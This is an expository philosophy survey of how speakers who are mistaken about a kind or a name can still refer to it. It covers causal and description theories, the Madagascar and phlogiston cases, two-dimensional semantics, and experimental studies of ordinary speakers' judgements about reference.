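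The actual history is more complicated. According to the Digital Silk Road Project's *Notes on Marco Polo*, Polo's original form was probably "Mogedascio", a version of "Mogadishu", and "Madagascar" is a misreading of it. In the late fifteenth century, Martin Behaim relied on Polo when he put an island of Madagascar on his globe. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive change of reference to the sixteenth century.

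*The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a simplified version of the story. Polo hears sailors use a name for part of the mainland and intends to use it for whatever they were talking about. His readers intend to use it as he did. Everyone therefore meets Kripke's condition for borrowing a name, and nobody decides to rename anything. But Polo comes to believe the place is an island, and mapmakers draw it as one. A sea captain, Diogo Dias, later comes across a large island off the African coast and takes it for the one on his map. The chain of borrowing leads back to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

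The reference of "Madagascar" changed because people went on to use the name for a particular island that they could see, visit and chart. If nobody had acted on Polo's belief that Madagascar was an island, it would have remained an ordinary mistake, so the case does not show that false beliefs change reference by themselves. Burgess contrasts it with Kripke's story about Gödel by distinguishing beliefs about a particular thing from beliefs about whatever fits a description. Sailors had beliefs about that very island. A student who credits Gödel with Schmidt's theorem may believe that whoever proved it was clever, but she has not met Schmidt and taken to calling him "Gödel".

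Kripke accepted the example. In remarks added to *Naming and Necessity*, he suggested that a present intention to refer to a particular thing can override the earlier intention to preserve a name's reference, and that the social character of naming might explain why. Without some restriction, this suggestion implies that names change their reference in cases where they don't. The two people who mistook Smith for Jones intended to talk about the man raking leaves, but "Jones" did not become Smith's name.

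Devitt's theory of multiple groundings helps explain the difference. On his view, the first naming is only one of many occasions that tie a word to a thing. Whenever somebody uses the name while perceiving its bearer, the use "grounds" the name in that bearer again. One remark about Smith makes little difference to a name with thousands of groundings in Jones. But sailors kept calling the island "Madagascar" while looking at it, until nearly all the name's groundings were in the island. During the change, the name may have partially referred to both places. Devitt gives no exact number of groundings that completes the change, and it is hard to believe there is one.

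Kind terms can change reference in the same way. In *Indeterminacy and reference*, Raatikainen gives "turkey", along with "Madagascar", as an example of a word that has switched reference. English speakers used "turkey" for the guinea fowl, an African bird, before they settled on the American bird that now has the name. He also thinks that an everyday kind term can become more determinate, without radically changing its meaning, as people examine more samples and learn more about the kind.

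Michaelson proposes that someone can name a thing without intending to. Whether a use of a word is a new naming or just a mistake depends on whether people go on to build a regular practice on it. Events often have features that depend on what happens later. In Michaelson's example, Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, Dias's use of "Madagascar" counts as naming the island because later speakers kept using the word for it. Michaelson prefers to credit Dias rather than Polo with naming the island, since Polo had no way of thinking about it.

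The proposal explains why the same sort of slip is sometimes forgotten and sometimes starts a new use. It also implies that what Dias referred to depended partly on events after his death. Devitt's account of groundings avoids this implication, because later uses can change the word's reference without changing what an earlier speaker said. Michaelson leaves open whether kind terms work as he thinks names do.

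### When there is no such kind

In the robot story, there were plenty of cats, but nobody had realised what they were. Jerrold Katz held instead that there would be no cats in such a world, and that someone who said "Cats have turned out to be robots" would really mean that the things he had been calling "cats" were robots. Putnam answered that this kind of reinterpretation could be used to excuse any odd sentence. He thought "There are no cats" would be the right thing to say if people instead discovered that cats had been a collective hallucination, which would leave the word with nothing to refer to.

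Putnam admits that some words behave more as Katz expects. If pencils turned out to be living organisms, people might say either that pencils are organisms or that there are no pencils. "Hunter" applies only to those who hunt, so if nobody had ever hunted, there would never have been any hunters.

Intuitions differ about some cases. Amie Thomasson imagines ornithologists who name a new bird, the "Key sparrow", after watching what turn out to be mechanical models planted by a hoaxer. She thinks we would say there are no Key sparrows, but others think the name refers to the models. This case may differ from the robot cats because the ornithologists set out to name a kind of sparrow, while nobody needed a theory of animals to start talking about cats.

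"Phlogiston" is a clearer case of a term that fails to refer. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that things give off this substance when they burn. But burning things normally take up oxygen, and nothing does what the chemists thought phlogiston did. A causal theorist cannot just say that the word refers to whatever led people to introduce it, because it would then refer to fires. Raatikainen allows that highly theoretical terms may get their reference from descriptions. If "phlogiston" had to stand for a substance that burning things release and that makes them combustible, it stood for nothing. In that case, speakers who deferred to the chemists had no reference to borrow.

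Joseph Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" is harder to judge. In 1774 he heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brightly. He later found that mice lived longer in it than in ordinary air, and he breathed it himself. He thought it was air without its phlogiston. No gas fits that description, but the gas he collected was oxygen.

Kitcher argued in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) that different uses of "dephlogisticated air" could refer differently, because each use traces back to an event that fixed its reference, and a scientific expression may have several such events behind it. When Priestley explained his theory, he used the phrase for whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, and so referred to nothing, since phlogiston doesn't exist. When he reported that his chest felt light after breathing dephlogisticated air,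 he was referring to the gas he had inhaled, which was oxygen, so his report could be true even though his theory was false.

Kitcher's account makes good sense of Priestley's laboratory reports, but Priestley did not think he was using "dephlogisticated air" in two ways. If he reasoned that dephlogisticated air keeps mice alive because it lacks phlogiston, he took himself to be giving a theory of the very gas in the jar. On Kitcher's account, it may be unclear whether such a sentence is a false claim about oxygen or a claim about nothing. Field's notion of partial reference would describe Priestley's mixed usage without sorting his uses one by one, but it would make his simple reports about breathing the gas less clearly true.

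Iikawa and Sasaki point out that Antoine Lavoisier was also wrong about oxygen. He took it to be the source of all acids, a belief that was central to his theory, yet we still say that he was talking about oxygen. They suggest that later scientists determine which of a term's descriptions matter, and so what earlier speakers referred to. A simpler explanation is that Lavoisier, like Priestley, had the gas in his apparatus, whereas no chemist ever had a sample of phlogiston.

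Unicorns raise the opposite problem, because something might fit the description and still not belong to the kind. Kripke thinks that finding fossils of animals that looked just like the unicorns of legend would not by itself show that there had been unicorns, since the legend might have no connection with those animals. Marco Polo reported seeing unicorns in Sumatra and complained that they were ugly and nothing like the ones in European stories. They were almost certainly rhinoceroses. Polo misapplied the word if the legend began with storytellers. But if it began with garbled accounts of rhinoceroses, the word may once have referred to them and lost that reference as people came to use it for a fictional creature, a kind of change Kripke also allowed for.

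### Must most of a speaker's beliefs be true?

Davidson proposed a more general limit in *Thought and Talk* (1975). He argued that what a belief is about depends on its place in a pattern of other beliefs, and that a person needs "endless true beliefs" about a subject before she can have a false one. His example is the ancient belief that the earth was flat. Davidson doubts whether we should say that someone is thinking about the earth if he shares none of our beliefs about it, such as that it is a large, cool, solid body circling a hot star.

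His reason comes from how we interpret other people. An interpreter who has to work out both what a speaker means and what she believes cannot start by assuming that she is usually wrong. If Nora says "There's a tree" mostly when trees are in view, the interpreter will take her to be talking about trees. If a translation made nearly everything she said absurdly false, the interpreter would have a reason to look for another.

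Kripke's examples don't show that somebody could be wrong about nearly everything and still have beliefs about anything. Some speakers' only distinctive belief about Peano is false, and the man in the street believes very little about Feynman, but these speakers have plenty of true beliefs about people, mathematics and science.

They count against Davidson's claim about each particular subject, if it requires substantial knowledge of that subject. He can reply that even Nora has endless true beliefs about elms, for example that they are living things, have roots and are bigger than mice. Davidson conceded in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) that there is probably no useful way to count beliefs, so "most" can only be a hint. Nora's true beliefs, however, are equally true of beeches. She may need them to think about trees at all, but they cannot explain why her word stands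 for elms and not for beeches. Kripke's chain of borrowing can explain that, and it is compatible with the need for a background of true belief.

Platts's test is whether the speaker's errors are intelligible, which is more useful to an interpreter than the proportion of true beliefs. Suppose a man says that his elm hums at night, that he keeps milk in it and that it needs a new plug. Almost any interpreter will conclude that he means a refrigerator. Although Nora's beliefs fit spruces better than elms, an interpreter can easily understand how someone might believe those things about elms, but not how someone might believe that he keeps milk in one.

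Davidson also came to give causes a larger role, holding that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. This brings him closer to Kripke and Putnam, and it fits the man who says "elm" when he sees a refrigerator. It doesn't directly cover Nora, whose beliefs about elms came from what people told her, but the people who first used the word did see elms.

### One speaker's error and everyone's

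Nora borrows her word from other people, and their practice makes it a mistake for her to call a spruce an elm. A community as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so whether its word refers depends on what its members have applied the word to, or on whether anything fits the description used to introduce it.

It can be unclear whether a whole community has misused a word when there is no outside practice to appeal to. Iikawa and Sasaki describe Mark Wilson's example of druids who drifted to a desert island long ago and speak a language like Old English. When they see an aeroplane for the first time, they call it a "bird". If they had found it crashed on the ground, they would have called it a "house". Their earlier use of "bird" may not have settled whether the word applied to flying machines, in which case they are extending it rather than misusing it. But a single druid who called an aeroplane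 a "bird" at an airport, intending to speak as the English speakers around him did, would be wrong.

Suppose Nora and her descendants settle in a remote valley where elms grow. They teach their children the word "elm" by pointing to the elms, but they all believe, as Nora does, that the trees are conifers. "Elms are conifers" remains false however many generations repeat it, because their word still refers to elms. Suppose instead that the valley has only spruces, which the settlers mistake for elms and point to when they teach the word. After a few generations, they have lost touch with everyone who uses it differently. At first the settlers are wrong about which trees are elms, and for a time there may be no definite answer to what their word refers to. Eventually it refers to spruces, and Nora's great-grandchildren are right when they say that elms are conifers.

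## Can a description theory explain how mistaken speakers refer?

Defenders of the description theory can agree that what the settlers pointed to mattered more than what they believed about conifers. They reply that Kripke and Putnam looked at the wrong beliefs. Besides her beliefs about elms, Nora has beliefs about the word "elm", such as that other people use it and that she got it from some of them. A description drawn from those beliefs might pick out elms no matter how wrong she is about the trees.

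### Descriptions that mention the word

The simplest such description is deferential: "the kind that the people I got the word from call 'elm'". Nora got the word from her aunt, who used it for elms, so the description fits elms, not spruces. Her belief about conifers makes no difference, because the description doesn't mention leaves or cones. *In Defense of Historical Chain-Descriptivism* proposes a similar description for names, and adds that a series of these descriptions must lead back through earlier speakers to the start of the chain.

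The same approach works for Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech. Kipper and Soysal point out that he knew, at least implicitly, that people call elms "elms" and beeches "beeches". They suggest that he associated "elm" with a description like "the species of tree that my linguistic community calls 'elm'". His duplicate on Twin Earth associates the same description with "elm", but when the duplicate uses it, "my linguistic community" refers to a different community, which uses "elm" for beeches. The two men's words therefore differ in extension, as Putnam said.

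Causal descriptivism, defended by David Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson, borrows more from Kripke. It builds into the description whatever relation the causal theorist thinks connects a word with its referent. Nora's description would be roughly "the kind at the origin of the causal chain that leads to my use of 'elm'". Lewis gave only rough examples, such as "the causal source of this token". In a passage that Soames quotes, he told readers who wanted details of the relation to consult the causal theorists.

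This version also covers mistakes that everyone makes. If gold were really blue, the metal at the origin of the chain would still be gold. Reptiles that looked exactly like tigers would not be tigers, because nobody had reptiles in view when the word came into use. The causal descriptivist can copy the causal theorist's verdict on any case. Kripke anticipated this in a footnote that Raatikainen quotes. He observed that if any theory states the conditions for being a name's referent, the referent uniquely satisfies those conditions, so some description theory must be "trivially true". He thought such a description would be quite unlike the ones that Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

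### An argument from Kripke's own premises

Kipper and Soysal use two principles about intentions that they find in Kripke to argue that the description is more than a trivial copy.

1. If a speaker intends to use a word for all and only the things with a certain property, then her word refers to those things, and it does so because of her intention.
2. If an outside relation, such as a causal chain, explains what her word refers to, then she intends to refer to whatever stands in that relation.
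3. So whenever a causal chain seems to explain what a word refers to, the speaker has an intention that explains it, and the description theory is true.

Kripke accepted cases of the first principle. He allowed that anyone can decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Kipper and Soysal base the second principle on his remark about naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". A speaker who does this doesn't intend to keep the name's earlier reference, and so doesn't keep it.

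The second principle is weaker. Devitt holds that a speaker needs the intention only when she learns the word. Kipper and Soysal object that Alf, the patient with the pain in his thigh, could then never decide to use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments. But Devitt can allow that a new decision changes the reference. It doesn't follow that Alf has to keep renewing the old intention if he makes no such decision.

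Kipper and Soysal reject a fallback of this sort, on which a chain determines reference by default unless the speaker has contrary intentions. They hold that a speaker intends a word to refer to the things with a certain property if and only if she is disposed to adjust her confidence in what she says with the word to fit any information she has about those things. They imagine Ella, who becomes almost certain that the person at the origin of her chain for "Gödel" won the Einstein Award in 1951. She is perfectly rational, yet her confidence that Gödel won it stays at 0.1. It would be odd to insist that her "Gödel" refers to the person at the origin of the chain. Since a speaker either is disposed to adjust her confidence in this way or isn't, Kipper and Soysal think no speaker can be neutral, and so the chain never determines reference by default.

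Nora would pass this test. If she learned that the trees her aunt called "elms" had broad leaves, she would stop saying that elms are conifers. But a causal theorist would also expect her to change her mind, because she knows that she and her aunt share a word. Her readiness to do so is good evidence of what she refers to by "elm", but it may not be what makes the word refer to elms.

### Circular or idle?

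Nora's deferential description does not break Kripke's rule against circularity, because it relies on her aunt's use of the word, not her own. Jackson considers the objection that a description theory only passes the problem of reference from one expression to another, and replies that the theory explains a name's reference in terms of the properties things have. Having been called an "elm" is one of a tree's properties, just as its height is.

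But not everyone can rely on somebody else. If Nora and her aunt each used "elm" only for whatever the other called "elm", the word would stand for nothing. Searle accepted that some speakers must have a more substantial description for the rest to rely on. Raatikainen objects that the word would then have one meaning for those speakers and another for everybody else. A causal descriptivist can avoid relying on experts by ending the chain at the first samples.

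Soames has a different objection, that the causal descriptivist gets the explanation backwards. Consider the description "whatever those earlier uses referred to, from which my present use inherits its reference". Elms fit it only because something else has already made Nora's word refer to elms, so Soames thinks that their fitting it can't explain why her word refers to them. The causal descriptivist could avoid the words "refer" and "inherit" by spelling out the causal relation, but nobody has managed to state it completely. Soames thinks the best non-circular descriptions speakers can normally offer pick out the right thing only in some cases.

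Even a complete causal description might not help explain reference. Raatikainen argues that if Nora's word stands in the right causal relation to elms, that relation is enough to explain why the word refers to them, so a description of the relation is redundant. In *Names, descriptions and causal descriptions. Is the magic gone?*, Martí makes a similar argument about the moment of naming. Suppose that people point to some trees and say "Let's call these elms", and that their conventions make this enough to name the kind. An accurate description of the conventions then plays no part in naming the kind, just as a guest's accurate account of a wedding plays no part in marrying the couple.

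Lewis replied, in a passage Martí quotes, that causal descriptivism explains how reference through causal chains depends on conventions that could have been different, and why such reference is part of what speakers know in common. A community could use every kind term for whatever best fits the speaker's own beliefs. If Nora belonged to it, her word could have exactly the same history and yet refer to spruces. So the causal chain determines the reference only because of how the community uses kind terms. This is a good point, but it supports a claim about the community's practice more than a claim about a description in Nora's mind. Martí notes that people can know how to follow a convention without knowing a description of it, and the causal theorist can accept that they know how to name things and pass the names on.

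### What a speaker knows without being able to say it

Kripke's "Cicero" case showed that a speaker can be wrong about where she got a word. If Nora came to think she had learnt "elm" from a neighbour who used it for beeches, the description "what my neighbour calls 'elm'" would pick out beeches. But "what the people I got the word from call 'elm'" would still pick out elms, because those people include her aunt, whatever Nora now thinks. A carefully worded deferential description therefore picks out the right kind even when the speaker makes this sort of mistake.

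A description theory has more trouble with a speaker who has no beliefs about the matter, such as a four-year-old who repeats that there is an elm in her garden. Causal descriptivism makes this problem worse. Raatikainen, following Devitt and Sterelny, objects that on this view every competent speaker would need to know the complete and correct theory of reference, which probably nobody knows.

Jackson answers that the knowledge is tacit. A child can hear that "tree big the" is wrong without being able to state a rule of word order. Similarly, Jackson holds that people can say what a word would refer to in any situation described in enough detail. Some property must guide these answers, though it may be a long disjunction that nobody could write down. He takes Kripke's own examples as evidence, since readers who agree that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel if Schmidt had proved the theorem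 show that they associate the name with something other than the proof.

Soames finds three faults in this argument. First, readers can reject a proposed description after thinking of a single case in which it fails, but this doesn't show that they could judge every case correctly. They might disagree about a speaker with conflicting intentions, such as the one who mistakes Smith for Jones, even if the name does refer to somebody. Second, their judgments would have to yield a noncircular description, and nobody has shown how to do this without using other names and kind terms to describe the cases. Third, Soames thinks Jackson confuses what a word refers to, which is a matter of convention, with how it came to have that reference, which speakers needn't know.

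If tacit knowledge counts, the description theory also requires much less of speakers than it used to. Raatikainen imagines Jack, who knows no French but associates every French general term with "the things this word is true of". On this theory, Jack could refer to elms with "orme" the first time he heard it. Raatikainen concedes that a causal theorist need not object to this result. Older description theorists would have objected, however. Strawson, for example, thought a name was worthless to a speaker who didn't know whom or what it stood for.

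If the new descriptions are meant to give a term's meaning, they face the objection Putnam made to Searle, that synonyms such as "elm" and "Ulme" would have different descriptions. Kroon and Jackson answer that their descriptions only determine reference, so they give up the older theory's explanation of how identity statements can be informative. A theory of reference is still enough to answer whether error changes what Nora refers to.

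### Two contents for one word

David Chalmers and Jackson have developed Jackson's idea about judging cases into two-dimensional semantics. On this view, a word like "water" has two contents, one that depends on how the speaker is disposed to apply it and another that also depends on how the world is. Chalmers calls them the primary and secondary intensions, and Jackson calls them the A-intension and C-intension.

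On Jackson's general picture of language, people use sentences to convey how things are. In *Why We Need A-Intensions*, he treats what they convey as a division among possible worlds. If Nora says that there is an elm in the garden, she divides the worlds where that is so from the worlds where it isn't. But we can draw this division in two ways, because we can consider a possible world either as a way things might actually be or as a way things could have been.

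Suppose that in world A, the actual world, Nora's word "elm" goes back to people who named elms, and that in world B it goes back to people who named beeches. If B turned out to be the actual world, Nora would be disposed to call beeches "elms" once she knew the history. That is part of her word's primary intension. But since A is actual, her word stands for elms even when she talks about what would have happened in B. She could truly say that if history had gone as in B, people would have used "elm" for trees that are not elms.

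| Content of Nora's "elm" | What it is true of in world A | What it is true of in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intension (each world taken as actual) | elms | beeches |
| Secondary intension (A is actual) | elms | elms |

We can write *E*(*v*, *w*) for the things in world *w* that the word is true of if *v* is the actual world. The primary intension takes each world *w* to *E*(*w*, *w*), and the secondary intension takes it to *E*(A, *w*), where A is the actual world. Both give *E*(A, A) for the actual world, but they can differ for other worlds.

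Nora's belief that elms are conifers changes neither the primary nor the secondary intension of her word "elm", so long as she would give up the belief on learning what the trees her aunt wrote about were like. She would change the primary intension if she resolved to call nothing an "elm" unless it bore cones, whatever anyone else said. The secondary intension would change too, because her new rule would not pick out elms in the actual world. But that would be a decision about how to use a word, and a false belief could have the same effect only if she treated it as a rule that no information about other people's usage could overturn.

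A change in the primary intension need not affect the secondary one. A botanist who relies on her own ability to recognise elms may have a different primary intension from Nora's and still use "elm" for the same trees. According to Raatikainen, Chalmers grants that such intensions do not serve as public meanings. They are closer to the narrow content that he attributed to Alf.

Nimtz (2004) reports the stronger claim that someone with a scientific description of the world could deduce ordinary truths about water using only her grasp of the concepts. This looks most plausible for water, which Jackson and Chalmers describe roughly as the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and rivers around here. Raatikainen objects that people know far more about water than about most kinds. He imagines medieval peasants in northern Europe whose priest reads to them about spikenard, myrrh and alabaster,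 and who may not know whether these are plants, animals or metals. They have no description like "clear, drinkable liquid" to use. A two-dimensionalist can say that the peasants' primary intensions are almost wholly deferential, but then their grasp of the words contributes very little beyond an intention to speak as the priest does.

*Substance and Significance* (2023) objects instead that, on Jackson's account, the claim that water is essentially H2O is true only because a related sentence is trivially necessary, when the claim was supposed to be about the nature of a substance. This objection affects how we should understand necessity, but not whether a speaker with false beliefs about water can refer to it.

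### Does externalism need hidden essences?

Description theorists have also attacked the causal theory's account of kinds. In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2018), Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss argue that Kripke and Putnam's account depends on micro-essentialism, which they think is untenable. Micro-essentialism holds that all members of a natural kind share a microscopic structure that explains their observable properties and that they must have in any possible situation. If Häggqvist and Wikforss are right, the samples may have no hidden nature that could determine what else a word applies to, and some description would have to determine it instead.

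They favour a more sophisticated cluster theory. Like the version Kripke discussed, it weights the descriptions, but it also allows descriptions of properties that are hard to observe. For details they refer to Lewis, whose cluster for "water" includes being a natural kind, being abundant around here and being what many people call "water". Wikforss, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?*, also questions whether natural kind terms form a semantic category of their own. She notes that even Putnam, in 1962, contrasted words like "bachelor", which have a single criterion, with cluster terms such as "crow". She adds that the label "natural kind term" seems not to have existed before the 1970s.

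Raatikainen replies that critics fail to separate three questions. People may use a description to introduce a kind term, but the term need not become synonymous with the description, and later speakers need not learn it. For example, glassmakers first knew uranium only as something that turned glass yellow, and when Martin Klaproth named it in 1789, nobody knew that it was radioactive. Few people who use the word now think of yellow glass, and it would be strange to say that they don't understand it. Häggqvist and Wikforss concentrate on how people introduce kind terms and say almost nothing about how others borrow them, so even if they are right about how terms are introduced, they have not shown that Nora needs a true description.

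Raatikainen also thinks the causal theory requires much less than micro-essentialism. It requires only that two things could differ in kind even though nobody can yet detect the difference. That difference might lie in their ancestry, or in a cluster of properties that no member has in full, and the boundary between the kinds might be vague. This suits elms, since what makes a tree an elm is more likely to be its ancestry than anything like a chemical formula.

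Raatikainen mentions African elephants, which biologists long counted as one species until genetic studies around 2010 convinced them that there were two. This shows that a difference in kind can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that the older word was ever true of only one of the species, and people still call both of them African elephants. Häggqvist and Wikforss are therefore right that hidden structure doesn't always settle what a word is true of. But the argument from ignorance and error depends only on cases like that of the miners in central Europe who, from the sixteenth century on, were dying of what people called "mountain sickness". People blamed arsenic in the ores. In 1879 the disease turned out to be lung cancer, and radon in the mines is now the accepted cause.

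A defender of the cluster theory can agree that people who blamed arsenic were wrong about the disease but were still talking about it. She will say that their other beliefs, such as that it was killing miners in those places, picked it out. Lewis conceded that Kripke had refuted the version of the theory that relied on famous deeds and other distinctive features. For kinds, those features would be the leaves, the cones and whatever else Nora would mention if asked what an elm is. With the descriptions that Lewis and Jackson proposed instead, Nora can be wrong about all of these and still refer to elms. So both camps accept that she told her visitor there was an elm in the garden. They disagree about whether her word refers to elms partly because of something she tacitly believes about the word, or only because of where she got it.

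## What do experiments on ordinary speakers show?

Kripke and Putnam expected ordinary speakers to agree that someone like Nora can be wrong about a kind and still talk about it. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have tested stories like theirs on people outside the debate, mostly students and paid online participants. The answers have varied more than either man would have predicted.

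### Gödel in New Jersey and Hong Kong

The best-known study, *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004), was about names. It compared 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey with 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong. Both groups read stories in English. In one, adapted from Kripke, John's only belief about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Gödel stole the proof. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit. In a similar story, a Hong Kong schoolgirl's only belief about the astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih is that he worked out the times of the solstices, but he stole the discovery.

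Students scored a point each time they chose the thief, the answer the causal-historical theory predicts. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63, so they chose the thief about 56% and 32% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Machery and colleagues had predicted this difference from earlier research in which East Asians relied more on similarity and Westerners more on causes, but they grant that their results do not establish this explanation. Answers also varied within each group, and over two-fifths of the Western answers went against Kripke's view.

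Two other stories described speakers whose beliefs about a person were all false. In one, German pupils learn that Attila was a merciless king who drove out the Romans and founded Germany. The legend actually began with Raditra, a gentle nobleman in what is now Poland, but centuries of retelling changed his name and left nothing true in the story. The students had to say whether a pupil who talks about Attila is talking about Raditra or a fictional person. In the other story, retelling had turned a helpful monk into a noble thief in much the same way. The two groups of students did not differ significantly on these stories. The Western students chose the real man a little over 60% of the time, and the Chinese students did so about 66% of the time.

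The Chinese students therefore gave Kripke's answer about twice as often when the speaker's beliefs fitted nobody as when they fitted somebody else. Machery and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say a speaker is talking about no one, but also worry that the longer stories were confusing. If the suggestion is right, people's judgements may depend less on whether the speaker's beliefs are wrong than on whether those beliefs fit someone else. Nora's beliefs fit spruces, so her case is closer to Gödel's than to Attila's.

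### What the question left open

*In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson 2012) objects that "Who is John talking about?" sounds like a question about whom John has in mind, not about whom the name refers to. It proposes looking at which statements speakers withdraw. Suppose a woman thinks Aristotle wrote the *Republic* and says that Aristotle commits a fallacy in one of its passages. She then learns that Plato wrote the book. If the description "the author of the *Republic*" fixed the reference of her "Aristotle", she could choose her words differently in future but insist that her original sentence was true. If she withdraws the sentence, she was using the name as Kripke says.

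The same test would work for Nora. If she says that elms stay green all winter and a botanist corrects her, she can admit her mistake or insist that she was right about the trees she meant. The 2004 study did not give its students this kind of choice.

Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2011) found another ambiguity. The reader knows about the theft but John does not, so a student might answer from either point of view. With the original wording, 39% of their participants gave Kripke's answer. The figure fell to 22% when the question stressed John's point of view and rose to 57% when it stressed the narrator's. With a still clearer version of the narrator's question, it reached 74% among nonphilosophers.

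These ambiguities do not explain all of the variation. In a 2015 study, Machery and two colleagues told participants to disregard whom John might intend to talk about, and Chinese participants still gave fewer Kripkean answers than Americans. Other researchers used the clarified narrator's question and also found a difference between East Asian and Western participants. The original stories were in English, so Hong Kong students might have misunderstood how English names work, but Machery et al. (2010) found evidence that the language did not cause the original result.

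Ichikawa and colleagues also reply that Kripke's case does not rest on the Gödel story. His first argument against the description theory concerns people who know only that Feynman is a physicist, and the experiment did not test that. Kripke also allowed that descriptions fix the reference of a few names, such as "Jack the Ripper". If he was wrong about "Gödel", there are just a few more such names than he thought. Ichikawa and colleagues add that a causal descriptivist would give the same answer as Kripke, so the study tests only versions of the description theory whose descriptions are generally about the person rather than the name.

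This reply works well for speakers who know too little, but less well for those who are mistaken. As Ichikawa and colleagues say, the Gödel and Peano cases are Kripke's only argument in *Naming and Necessity* against a more modest theory, on which a speaker's description fixes the reference if she takes it to fit a single thing. If Nora believes that elms are Britain's traditional Christmas trees, she has such a description, and it fits Norway spruce. The disagreement about Gödel therefore has some bearing on her case, provided that people treat kind terms as they treat names.

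People seem to side with Kripke more often when they use a name than when they answer a question about it. Devitt and Nicolas Porot (2018) asked participants whether statements containing a name were true. For the statements that the description theory would count as true, 95% of the answers about "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" went against the theory, as did 81% in a follow-up with the name "Ambiorix".

### Robot cats in London

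In *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested kind terms before anyone had tested names in this way. Their participants were students at two London universities, 28 in the first experiment and 37 in the second. Each student read three stories about each of seven kinds: cats, water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. In one story about cats, scientists discover that cats can't miaow and that parasites in their fur make the noise. In another, a vet finds that one pet, Tibby, is a robot controlled from Mars. In the third, which follows Putnam, all cats turn out to be robots, including Tibby.

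After each story, the students marked each statement in pairs such as "Cats do exist" and "Cats do not exist" as true or false. A more demanding pair concerned membership in the kind. One statement was that Tibby is a cat and people had been mistaken in thinking her a mammal, and the other was that she is a Martian-controlled robot and not a cat. The table gives the share of pairs answered as Kripke and Putnam would, with all seven kinds combined. Guessing would produce 25%.

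| Discovery | Existence, first / second experiment | Membership, first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The whole kind lacks a familiar feature (no cat miaows) | 97% / 98% | 85% / 89% |
| One individual has the wrong nature (only Tibby is a robot) | 95% / 89% | 46% / 47% |
| The whole kind has an unexpected nature (all cats are robots) | 88% / 87% | 58% / 76% |

Braisby and colleagues conclude that people do not use kind terms as Kripke and Putnam say. They give more weight to the membership statements, because someone who agrees that cats exist may mean only that the things people have been calling "cats" exist. When the whole kind had an unexpected nature, many students contradicted themselves, giving the same answer to both membership statements in 31% of pairs in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Most students in the second experiment thought such answers inconsistent,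 but these students gave them as often as the others did. Braisby and colleagues think that "cat" has more than one sense, so that Tibby can be a cat in one sense and not in another.

The results support Putnam more than this conclusion suggests. About 11% of the pairs of answers in the first experiment, and 9% in the second, neither contradicted themselves nor agreed with him. These were the only pairs in which students consistently denied that something like Tibby still belonged to the kind when the whole kind had turned out differently, which is what Katz would have said about robot cats. Very few answers therefore supported the view that a mistake about the nature of the whole kind leaves a word with nothing to refer to.

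The story about a single robot is more awkward for Kripke and Putnam. They would say that if cats are animals, a single robot that looks like a cat is not one, just as fool's gold is not gold. But in 20% of the pairs in the first experiment and 34% in the second, students consistently said that the odd individual belonged to the kind. The students may have been thinking of Tibby as a pet they had known for years, but appearances evidently have some influence on how people apply these words.

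Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) came closer to testing how people treat their own past mistakes. Their participants read about a substance that experts believed to have the same deep structure as a familiar one, and judged whether it was the same substance. They then learned that the experts had been wrong, and said whether their earlier judgement had been, strictly speaking, correct. About 69% of these answers fitted Kripke and Putnam's view. Only 17% of participants chose the option "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", which is surprising if people recognise two senses of such words.

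### Two senses or one mixed one?

Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, used stories that separately varied whether a speaker had false beliefs about a kind and whether the word had reached the speaker from a different source. In two experiments, both factors influenced people's judgements about reference. The results were much the same for natural kinds and for "nominal" kinds, whose members have only a definition in common.

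Genone and Lombrozo found that the same individuals judged by both descriptions and causes, which suggests that the mixed results did not come from two groups of people, each using only one. They suggest a hybrid theory on which a single meaning combines the two. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) also found that judgements shifted with the context, and that some participants seemed to contradict themselves. But they concluded that kind terms are ambiguous, with one sense tied to a description and another to a causal history. Martí (2015), in *General Terms, Hybrid Theories and Ambiguity*, examines the two studies together because both report variation in how people think general terms apply but propose entirely different accounts of it.

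Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, defend a version of the two-sense view. In their account, people judge by superficial features in one sense and by deeper causal properties in the other, so the liquid on Twin Earth can be water in the first sense but not the second. A more realistic experiment concerned a fish that scientists had created by modifying salmon genes. Participants were less willing to call it a salmon in a scientific context than in a legal one. Tobia et al. (2017), an earlier draft, also describes a study of graduate students at elite universities and concludes that people use two sets of criteria to classify natural kinds.

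Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, think the salmon experiment is the best evidence that descriptions matter, because the word is familiar and the story is believable. They still doubt that "salmon" is ambiguous. People regularly use an ambiguous word such as "bank" in both of its senses, but Devitt and Porter see no sign that people regularly use "salmon" for fish with the superficial features of salmon on some occasions and for fish that are genetically salmon on others. On the hybrid theory they prefer, the superficial features and the causal history normally pick out the same fish, and when they conflict there may be no fact about whether "salmon" applies.

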